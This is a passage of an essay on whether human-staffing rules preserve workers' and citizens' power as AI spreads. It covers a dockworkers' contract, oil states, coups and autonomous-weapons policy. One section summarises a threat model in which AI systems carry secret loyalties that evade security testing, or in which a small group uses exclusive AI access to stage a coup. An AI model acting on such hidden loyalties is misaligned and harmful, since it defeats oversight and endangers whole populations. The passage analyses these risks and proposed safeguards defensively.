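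Some jobs may not need legal protection because people prefer a human to do them. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", an idea from Korinek and Juelfs, who give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If parishioners insist on a human priest, their preference protects the job whatever the law says. But Korinek and Juelfs expect the preference to weaken in some cases. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might be hard to justify exposing defendants to human error. Robot priests might also become indistinguishable from human ones, and the law might then have to require a priest's employer to disclose whether the priest is human.

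### A rule that reserves 5 percent of tasks

Korinek and Suh's equations can show what a requirement is worth to workers and what it costs everyone else. Suppose machines can do every task, but the law reserves 5 percent of tasks for people. All workers move into the reserved tasks, and machines do the rest. With one unit of labour and the productivity term set to 1, output and pay are:

`Y = 1 / (0.95² / K + 0.05²)`

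`w = 0.05² × Y²`

Here `K` is the number of machines per worker. These formulas assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so buyers don't easily give up the reserved tasks. If the price of those tasks doubles relative to the others, the ratio of reserved tasks to other tasks that buyers use falls by only about 29 percent. Without the rule, a worker earns 1, the same as a machine, and output is `K + 1`.

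| Machines per worker | Price of machine work under the rule | Output without the rule | Output with the rule | Worker's pay with the rule | Labour's share with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 101 | 87 | 19 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1,001 | 294 | 216 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10,001 | 386 | 373 | 97% |

With 19 machines per worker, the rule doesn't reduce output, because people would do about 5 percent of the work anyway. As machine work gets cheaper, the reserved tasks become scarce relative to it and their price rises sharply. With 1,000 machines per worker, workers earn 216 times what they would without the rule. They also have great bargaining power, because a strike by all of them would stop production. Without the rule, the same strike would only reduce output from 1,001 to 1,000.

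But the incentive to repeal the rule grows faster than the workers' pay. Between the last two rows, pay rises from 216 to 373, while the output lost to the rule rises from 707 to 9,615. Pay can never exceed 400, while the lost output can grow without limit. Korinek and Suh find the same trade-off when they simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all of its potential output.

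The machines' owners would gain the most from repeal. With 1,000 machines, their income is 78 under the rule and 1,000 without it. After repeal, they could pay each worker an extra 215 to replace the lost wages and still keep 785, about ten times what they had before. Everyone could therefore be better off without the rule, as long as the owners kept paying after workers lost the power to stop production.

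These results depend heavily on demand. The next table keeps 1,000 machines per worker and changes only how easily buyers can replace the reserved tasks with others.

| Elasticity of substitution | Worker's pay | Labour's share | Output lost to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 216 | 73% | 71% |
| 1 | 43 | 5% | 14% |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 7 | 0.7% | 4% |

If the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 1, labour's share of income stays at 5 percent however many machines there are. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves a matching result for an economy with an essential physical task that computers can never do. At an elasticity of 2, the rule costs little enough that it might survive, but a strike by every worker would reduce output by only about 1.4 percent. Owners therefore have strong reasons to remove a requirement that gives workers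 a lot of power.

The example also assumes that everyone can enter the protected jobs. Suppose a licence limits the reserved tasks to a fifth of workers, and the rest have to compete with machines. With 1,000 machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.5, a licensed worker would earn about 348 and an unlicensed one about 0.005. Without the rule, the unlicensed worker would have earned 1. The shortage of licensed workers makes the licence valuable, but it also holds back the whole economy and makes the work that unlicensed workers and machines compete for almost worthless. Real economies would not produce such extreme figures, but a requirement can strengthen some workers at the expense of others.

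### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union of dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, has a contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. The contract restricts automation until September 30, 2030. It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

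The text, USMX's *Master Contract*, says that:

- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment. "Fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- They may not introduce new technology until they have agreed staffing levels and protections with the union, or completed a set procedure.
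- New cranes that stack containers in the yard may be remotely operated, but each needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.

The definition in the first rule is narrow, since a terminal where one person supervised 50 machines would not be "devoid of human interaction". The rule on yard cranes partly addresses this by tying the number of operators to the number of machines. But when a terminal is serving only ships, local negotiators decide how many operators it needs.

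The union can delay new technology but can't always veto it. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree, after which a joint committee has 30 days to settle any remaining issues. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to binding arbitration. An employer could therefore win permission for a machine that the union opposes, as long as it is not one that is banned outright.

#### How the union won it

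The union struck for three days in October 2024. gCaptain's *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* reports that the strike ended with a tentative deal on wages and an extension of the old contract to January 15, 2025. The two sides agreed on automation terms on January 8, and nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the contract. The top basic wage will rise from $39 to $63 an hour over six years.

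Political support also helped. Chirls reported in *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* that the union's president, Harold Daggett, credited Donald Trump, who had backed the union after meeting Daggett at Mar-a-Lago in December. Daggett was praising an ally, so his comments don't show how much the support mattered, but the employers knew that the incoming president supported the union.

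The dockworkers won this contract mainly because the ports needed them. They used that leverage to protect their jobs against machines that employers might otherwise have bought by 2030. The bans also help preserve the union's power, because a port that still has human crane drivers in 2030 will be vulnerable to another strike. A staffing requirement works best when, as here, workers obtain it early and it keeps the employer dependent on them in practice as well as in law.

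Enforcing the contract depends on the same power. If an audit finds that a terminal has broken the technology rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day. That equals about 20 eight-hour shifts at the top wage of $63 an hour, so a terminal that eliminated more than 20 shifts a day could save money even after paying the penalty. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, despite a clause that otherwise forbids most strikes. But that threat is serious only while the port still needs its dockworkers.

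The contract protects its workforce only "for the term of this Master Contract". The union will have to bargain again in 2030, and by then employers may have seen what automated ports elsewhere can do. They could also send some cargo through ports the contract doesn't cover. The example of the reserved tasks suggests that the cheaper those machines become, the more employers will be willing to lose in a strike to get them.

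### Whether AI is already replacing workers

The evidence from 2026 does not yet show AI replacing workers generally, even in software, where it has spread unusually fast. The interviews in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* and the survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* suggest that AI threatens juniors' routine tasks more than work that needs judgement, though not at every company. The company that He and colleagues studied had more people reviewing code even after AI took over writing most of it.

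These findings partly conflict because they measure different things. An employer can take routine tasks away from juniors without dismissing anyone, and a growing company can hire more people even though each piece of work needs fewer of them. If the software company's volume of code had stayed the same, it would have needed only about half as many reviewers at the new workload per reviewer, and it might well have cut jobs.

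None of these studies measures employment across an economy, and the interviews and the survey report what people said rather than whom they hired. The studies also can't test the predictions of Restrepo or of Korinek and Suh, which concern an economy where machines can do every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse, so healthy employment today would be weak evidence that workers will keep their bargaining power.

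### Economic power without work

People may not need jobs to have economic power. Shareholders and pensioners already live on income from property, past contributions or taxes, and firms compete for their business whether or not they work. Restrepo suggests that a government could tax the owners of computing power to fund a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. The Joint Vienna Institute lecture *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) likewise proposes using part of the extra output to compensate workers.

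The example of the reserved tasks makes a strong case for giving workers a stake in the machines instead of protected jobs. With 1,000 machines per worker and no rule, a worker would need to own 21.5 percent of the machines to match the 216 she would earn under the rule. With 10,000 machines per worker, she would need only 3.7 percent. As the economy grows, a smaller stake can replace the protected job, without any loss of output. A stake can also support people who can't work, while a staffing requirement doesn't help them.

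Required work may not even offer much dignity in return for its cost. Restrepo points out that work has given people the sense that others would miss them. A person paid to sit beside a machine that can run without her earns a wage, but she probably doesn't get that sense of being missed.

The main objection to relying on property, pensions and benefits is that they are legal claims, and the institutions that uphold them may no longer need the people who hold them. A legislature can cut a universal income, and a pensioner who objects can't stop production. Supporters of ownership can answer that a protected job also exists only because the state or a contract requires it. Both claims are political, but a claim on income has the advantage that honouring it need not hold the economy back.

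Ownership may also have richer supporters than a job requirement does. Anyone with a large fortune wants the courts to protect property, and a law that protects all shareholders protects the small ones too. But a government can respect the property of a few large owners while cutting public pensions or taxing away small savings, and the large owners might gain from that. Unlike a pensioner, a required worker can stop production while the requirement is enforced.

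The dockworkers have tried to secure both kinds of protection. Containers eliminated much of the piece-by-piece cargo handling, and since 1960 the dockworkers' contracts have required a royalty on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. The dockworkers thus receive part of the gain from containers. Some of the royalties supplement eligible employees' wages, and others fund a health plan that also covers retired dockworkers and families.

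These payments have lasted more than 60 years, which is good evidence that workers can win a long-term share of the gains from automation. But that share can shrink. The royalty that began in 1960 is still $1 a ton, which buys less than a tenth of what it did then, although the ports now handle far more containers. Employers also still needed dockworkers throughout those years, and the dockworkers could strike if the payments stopped. The royalties therefore can't show whether employers would keep paying people whose labour they no longer needed.

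## Whether states stay accountable when they need fewer people

People who live on dividends, pensions or a universal income need the state to enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state moves the problem without solving it. When a government distributes the income from AI, its citizens rely for their living on a state that no longer relies on taxing their work. Whether they could count on that income would depend on why governments answer to citizens.

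One explanation is that governments need them. If that is right, AI threatens accountability, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers grant rights and respect them partly because they need people to pay taxes, run public offices and serve in the security forces.
2. AI can replace people in all three roles.
3. Once it has, a ruler loses less by ignoring or withdrawing those rights.
4. No other pressure makes up for the difference.
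5. Therefore governments become less accountable as AI replaces people.

A human-in-the-loop requirement could block the second step by keeping people in public offices and the armed forces even when machines could do the work. But the government it restrains can usually change the rule, so citizens would need to secure it while the government still depended on them.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and judges

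A state funded by taxes on people's work gains when its citizens are educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that the need for taxes, labour and soldiers pushed states towards more responsive institutions. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in public education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

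Suppose a government gets 90 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A crackdown that closes universities, jails union leaders and halves people's earnings would cost it 45 percent of its revenue. If only 10 percent came from people's work and AI companies paid the rest, the same crackdown would cost it 5 percent.

A government also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. AI could replace many of them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict unrest and stop it early, which would make revolution less viable as a last resort.

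Officials and judges can use their discretion to soften a harsh law in a particular case. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complex for citizens to use without help from AI. Rulers may find such systems attractive because, unlike human officials, the systems would not build up power of their own or check a ruler by challenging orders out of conviction.

In his interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud attributed Western democracy to competition between states. He argued that states that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better economies and armies. He expected voters to keep electing politicians who promised to keep humans in the loop, but he also expected competition to prevent those politicians from fulfilling that promise.

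Duvenaud also expected governments to restrict protest. Most people today have jobs and can't block roads all day, but if 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do, he thought no state could tolerate the protests it tolerates now. Wiblin pointed out a tension, since people would be losing power just when they had more time than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that the government would crack down because people could make so much trouble. His reply assumes that the government could suppress a large part of its population, which would be easier if it no longer needed human police.

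The first premise is that rulers concede rights "partly" because they need people. Ideas, rivalry between parties and fear of revolution also played a part. Looking at governments that have had little need for taxpayers is one way to separate the effect of that need from these other causes.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from outside rents, such as payments for oil, that few of its citizens work to produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes three ways in which such income might keep a government unaccountable:

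- Rentier effect: the government can keep taxes low, spend freely on patronage and discourage independent groups, so fewer people demand a say.
- Repression effect: the government can afford larger security forces.
- Modernisation effect: growth based on oil does not bring the education and specialised jobs that give workers bargaining power against elites.

Not every specialist accepts the link between taxes and representation. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. In his view, heavy taxes had caused revolts there but no pressure for democracy.

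Ross tested whether oil hinders democracy using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and compared the score with its oil exports five years earlier as a share of GDP. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. A country with oil exports worth 45 percent of GDP, about the level of Nigeria or Kuwait, scored about 1.6 points lower than an otherwise similar country with none. Exports of other minerals had roughly the same effect. Ross also found at least some support for all three explanations.

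However, this result depended on comparing countries with one another, and countries differ in ways that no data set records. A model with country fixed effects avoids this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he ran such a model.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused their criticism on that weakness. They assembled records going back to 1800 and used fixed effects to follow countries over long periods. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states one by one and concluded that resources might have harmed democracy in only eight.

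Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The effect after 1980 remained when they used fixed effects, as their critics had. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had drawn conclusions from the 53 states without comparing them with states that had few resources. Many oil states did become more democratic, but states with few resources made much more progress.

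Andersen and Ross think oil began to matter when governments took control of the profits. A few foreign companies had kept most of the money until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. This is plausible and fits the rentier theory well. But dividing history at 1980 also puts the end of the Cold War in the later period. Communism collapsed across much of Eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with oil revenue. The pattern also isn't universal. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

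On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can resist demands for democracy more easily, but does not always do so.

### How far AI income resembles oil income

Like oil, AI could bring in a great deal of money with little labour. The resemblance is closest if the government owns the source of the income or taxes it heavily, since Andersen and Ross found that oil had a strong effect only after governments had captured the profits. The proposal to treat computing power as a public resource and share out the returns would protect people's incomes, but it would also make the state less dependent on their work. If a few AI companies kept most of the profits instead, the government would need their cooperation and might end up answering to them.

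A government that lives on oil revenue can do without taxpayers, but it still needs people to staff its ministries and army. AI could replace those people too, so the danger may be greater than the experience of oil states suggests. It may also be smaller, because most Middle Eastern oil states were authoritarian before they captured the profits, whereas several of the countries adopting AI fastest have been democracies for generations.

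### Refusal in Moscow and Beijing

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power. They included the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded all the forces they needed. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier, refused to recognise their authority, and crowds gathered at the parliament building to protect him.

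The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers in the KGB's Alpha unit and the airborne forces did not carry out the assault. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night. The defence minister then withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Accounts differ on who refused to do what, and officers later had good reason to exaggerate their defiance, but the plotters had more than enough soldiers for an assault.

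In Beijing two years earlier, a commander's refusal had not prevented the killing of protesters. The Chinese government declared martial law on May 20, 1989, but crowds blocked the first troops, who withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters. The government arrested him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army advanced under other officers and took part in the killings of June 3 and 4. Estimates of the death toll range from the government's figure of about 200 civilians to several thousand.

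The Chinese government could replace Xu, and it did not depend on any one unit because it had brought in troops from several regions. The plotters in Moscow needed a few specialised units, whose officers knew that others were hesitating and could obey Yeltsin instead. Chinese soldiers had no rival government to turn to, and most had no way of learning what Xu had done.

#### Why numbers alone are not enough

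As with the ministry's thousand clerks, refusal by soldiers works best when the ruler can't do without them. Suppose a ruler has five army units, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing to clear a square. If the ruler needs all five, the order fails about 99 percent of the time, but if the ruler needs only one, it fails about 8 percent of the time.

Whether soldiers can follow one another's example also matters. When any one of the five units is enough to carry out the order, it fails 8 percent of the time if the units decide independently, but 60 percent of the time if they all decide alike. Rulers therefore have good reason to keep news of a refusal from spreading, and protesters to publicise it.

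Officers can also refuse more easily when the ruler doesn't control their careers. This independence is risky, because an army that nobody can discipline may stage a coup of its own.

### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that replacing human staff with AI would remove this check. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, because a few leaders can't hold a capital, run the ministries and guard prisoners by themselves. With enough capable AI, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

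- Political or military leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers build in secret loyalties. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later help with a coup.
- A few people gain exclusive access to the most capable AI and use its skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to build up power.

A rule requiring human staff would directly address only the first of these. If someone had planted a secret loyalty in an army's robots, the robots could still attack the people working beside them.

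Davidson and his co-authors therefore concentrate on the AI systems and those who control them. They want developers to set rules against helping with coups and have independent teams test whether the systems follow those rules. Developers would also audit the systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. The co-authors want governments to forbid the partisan use of official AI and to buy military systems from more than one supplier. They also want to ensure no single person directs enough of these systems to stage a coup.

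These safeguards are meant to recreate in software some of what made refusal work in Moscow. If all the robots run one model, they would probably all refuse an illegal order or all obey it, depending on who trained the model last. Using several suppliers helps because the ruler would have to corrupt several models, much as a plotter must win over several commanders.

The argument is a forecast, because nobody has staged such a coup. There is strong historical evidence for its first step, that even the most powerful rulers have needed others to carry out their orders. It is much less certain whether AI will soon be able to replace so many of those people, or whether auditors could find a loyalty that a skilled developer wanted to hide.

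### What a rule requiring human officials would have to say

Most oversight requirements would not preserve this check, because a single reviewer can satisfy them. A rule meant to preserve refusal would have to be a staffing requirement with unusual terms:

- It would cover the work that keeps a ruler in power, such as policing, guarding prisoners, collecting taxes and counting votes, as well as the decisions at the top.
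- It would tie the number of people to the number of machines, so that a force could not grow without recruiting more people.
- The machines would stop without those people's active cooperation, and a commander could not quickly transfer one officer's machines to another.
- Several bodies, such as regional governments and the legislature, would share the power to appoint and dismiss the officers.
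- Officers would have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, and nobody could punish them for refusing until a court had ruled on the order.

Such a rule could not make an exception for emergencies, because people who seize power often declare an emergency. The plotters in Moscow called themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency, and the Chinese government sent in its troops under martial law. Legislators would find the lack of an exception hard to accept, since a government most needs to act quickly during an invasion or an earthquake.

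A ruler willing to break the constitution will also be willing to break a staffing law. The law against coups did not stop the plotters in Moscow, but they depended on crews to operate their tanks. The third term matters most because it builds the need for people into the equipment. The legal terms still help before a crisis. If a government has obeyed them for years, a ruler who decides to break the law will have to persuade many officers and will have no robot army ready to replace them.

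This requirement would also be among the most expensive a state could adopt. If the cost argument is right, the state would face pressure to relax it in every budget, and nobody would see its benefit in a year without a coup.

### Institutions that outlast their causes

Elections, courts and the habit of obeying the law can outlast the conditions that produced them. The evidence on oil is consistent with this. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, judges the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from claiming that it destroys democracies. By his earlier measure, Norway relied more on oil exports in 1995 (13 percent of GDP) than Iran had in 1983 (12 percent), yet it remained a secure democracy. Botswana, first on his list of states that rely on other minerals, has held elections since independence in 1966. The party that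 had governed since then lost the 2024 election and left office.

Venezuela is a more worrying case because its elected leaders dismantled its independent institutions after 1999, with oil money to spend on their supporters. Oil was not the only cause, and the country had been a democracy with oil since 1958.

Norway and Botswana show that good institutions can survive when a government has a large income besides taxes. But Norway still taxes its people heavily, and both countries need human officials, police and soldiers. No democracy has yet been able to do without people in these jobs, so the two cases can't show whether democracy would survive if one could.

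Institutions may also protect people by lasting long enough for voters to adopt stronger safeguards. If courts and elections keep working for 30 years after workers are no longer needed, voters have 30 years to do this. They would have to act before the habits that sustain those institutions weakened.

### Voters who do not work

Pensioners already have political influence without working. If most adults stopped working, people without jobs would make up most of the electorate, and any party that wanted to win would have to offer them something. This is a good reason to doubt the fourth premise, at least where elections are fair. It also weakens Duvenaud's picture, in which people without work have no power left except protest.

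But a vote has force only if a government that loses it gives way. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The army's special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

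Elections and people's willingness to refuse orders support each other. South Korea's institutions worked partly because soldiers did not use all the force they had. Machines that obeyed only the president might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

A government would need many years to replace its soldiers with machines, though, and during that time it would still need their cooperation and still face elections. Voters who noticed the danger could stop the replacement then, much as the dockworkers won limits on automation while the ports still depended on them.

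### Officials who carry out repression

Human officials have often made repression possible. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for roughly every 180 citizens, as well as many more informers. Employing so many people did not restrain the state, because their job was to watch everyone else. A law protecting such jobs would mostly benefit the officers who held them.

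This objection defeats the idea that human staff are a safeguard in themselves. But the Stasi's size shows how much labour it took to watch a whole population, and software that could read everyone's messages would need far less. Even East Germany could not always rely on its own officials. When about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig on October 9, 1989, local officials held back the security forces, and the country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later.

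Rulers can also employ people without depending on their own citizens. Bahrain, third on Ross's list of oil-reliant states, has long recruited police from abroad, and in 2011 it put down mass protests after Saudi troops arrived to support the government. Its police would have satisfied a rule that required human officers. Even if the rule had reserved those jobs for citizens, the government could have met it without hiring from the Shia majority, which supplied most of the protesters and few of the police.

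## Human control over the use of force

Military rules on autonomous weapons are meant to keep people in charge of whom an army attacks in war. By contrast, soldiers who refuse an unlawful order at home protect people from their own government. The weapons rules are also a hard test of whether a human-in-the-loop requirement can last, because an army that approves attacks too slowly may lose the battle, a more serious loss than the money an insurer loses by reviewing claims too slowly.

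### What the American directive requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of the directive, says that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording demands less than it may seem to:

- The weapon's design must allow people to exercise judgement. The sentence does not say when they must do so.
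- The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A US government paper of 2018 called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ from one weapon or situation to another.
- A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force when she launches a weapon into an area, before anyone knows which targets it will find there.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". When the department released the revision, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

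| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Where the person is | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | On the loop | Required, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Outside the loop once it is active | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

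An operator can also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone sent to attack a column that the operator has seen is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to find and attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that it can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or prompt an operator for input. These reviews may prevent many bad attacks, but the officials judge a type of weapon and never see individual targets.

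The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A law summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

The department told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that its directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is true of an autonomous weapon only in the loose sense that somebody switched it on. It is wrong by Baum and Laux's causal test, because the weapon can attack a target that nobody has approved.

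### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. Supporters of the phrase have not agreed on an exact definition, but they broadly agree that a person must understand the target and its surroundings well enough to judge an attack, and must be able to limit or stop it.

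Forty-two states endorsed the phrase "meaningful human control" at the UN in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. Britain's defence ministry uses that phrase in one document and "appropriate human oversight" in another. NATO's wording is closer to that of the US directive on autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised for missing a chance to clear up its ambiguities.

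Suppose a commander launches a drone to patrol 100 square kilometres for two hours and attack any tank of a certain model. Under the directive, she exercised judgement when she launched it. If the weapon has passed its reviews, stays within the time and area she chose and complies with the law of war, it may attack without further approval from her.

A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether the commander knew who else was in the area and whether she could call the drone back if a tank crew surrendered. The supporter might accept ten minutes over empty desert but object to two hours near a town. So meaningful human control does not always require a separate approval for each attack either. The main difference is that it sets a standard for what the commander must know and be able to do, while the directive largely leaves her superiors to decide what is appropriate.

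### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on September 3, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. Annual reviews could help the rule keep up with the technology, but each one is also an opportunity to weaken it.

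The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions human oversight only once, in a charge that competitors neglect it. It states that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition with a person on the loop, or with one who reviews results afterwards. The memorandum therefore protects commanders' responsibility more clearly than it protects the chance to correct mistakes before an attack.

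Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the department that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict or expel US forces.

Some members of Congress want to put the rule into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

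A statute would be harder to weaken than a directive that the department can rewrite itself, but it would still have to be enforced. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two thirds. As with oversight rules in business, the requirement could remain in place while the capacity to enforce it shrinks.

### Speed and jamming

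The military counterpart of the cost argument is that human approval takes too long. Suppose 20 anti-ship missiles appear over the horizon 24 kilometres from a destroyer and approach at 300 metres per second. The crew has 80 seconds, or four seconds per missile, and some of that time passes while its own interceptors fly. If a person had to approve each shot, the crew would probably lose the ship. The directive already allows for this by exempting supervised defences against such attacks from senior review.

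Jamming creates a different problem. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the defender can try to jam the link as the drone approaches. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the defender cuts the link during those seconds, a drone that needs its pilot will miss, but one that software can steer may still hit.

Both examples are strong arguments against requiring approval at the last moment, but weaker ones against having a person choose the target, which the drone's pilot can do before the link fails. Russian and Ukrainian forces have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't cut. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, but it means jamming does not always force an army to give up human control.

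Speed can also be dangerous. If two automated forces respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm could become a battle before either government knows about it. Waiting for human approval slows an army in combat, but it can give leaders time to prevent a battle from starting.

### A game of restraint

Each side might prefer that both keep human approval, but fear being the only one to do so. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some US defence leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

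In a simple game that shows the problem, countries A and B each decide whether to require a person to approve every target or let their weapons select targets alone. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B requires approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B requires approval, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by requiring approval. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by requiring approval. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had required approval.

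Mutual restraint can become stable if a country no longer gains by automating alone. Suppose autonomous weapons hit friendly troops so often that a country gets only 2.5 by automating against a restrained rival. Neither country then has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But mutual automation is stable too, since a country that returned to human approval by itself would fall from 2 to 1. Restraint therefore still depends on each side believing that the other is holding back.

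Restraint can also last if the countries face the same choice every year and punish cheating. Suppose that once one catches the other automating, it automates permanently too. Restraint is then stable if:

`q ≥ [(1 − d) / d] × [(T − R) / (R − P)]`

Here `q` is the chance of catching a cheat in any one year, and `d` is how much a country values next year's payoff compared with this year's. `T` is the payoff from automating alone, `R` is the payoff from mutual restraint (3) and `P` is the payoff when both automate (2).

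| Payoff from automating alone | Value of next year compared with this year | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 11% |
| 8 | 90% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | No chance is high enough |

Even poor inspections can be enough to sustain the agreement when automation offers a small advantage and both governments think ahead. The agreement is likely to fail when automation could win a war outright, or when a government that fears defeat stops caring about the future. Restraint in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that restraint would last through a major war.

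#### What inspectors would have to detect

Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that they did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and argues that AI has no comparable test on which experts would agree.

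A drone that waits for human approval can have the same hardware as one that does not, so inspectors would have to confirm that drones in the field run the software they examined, and that nobody replaces it after they leave. They would also need to know whether the people giving approval exercise any real judgement. Few armies would let a rival study their targeting software so closely, because the rival would learn how to defeat it.

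Inspectors might find it easier to count people. An army with 500 trained operators could not carefully approve simultaneous attacks by most of its 100,000 attack drones. A count could expose an army that had too few people to comply, but it would not prove that a well-staffed army was complying. The paper also discusses a more modest option, in which rivals share information about their systems without agreeing to any limits.

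### Target approval in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he did not name, told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the early weeks of the war, and that the army had approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90 percent of the time.

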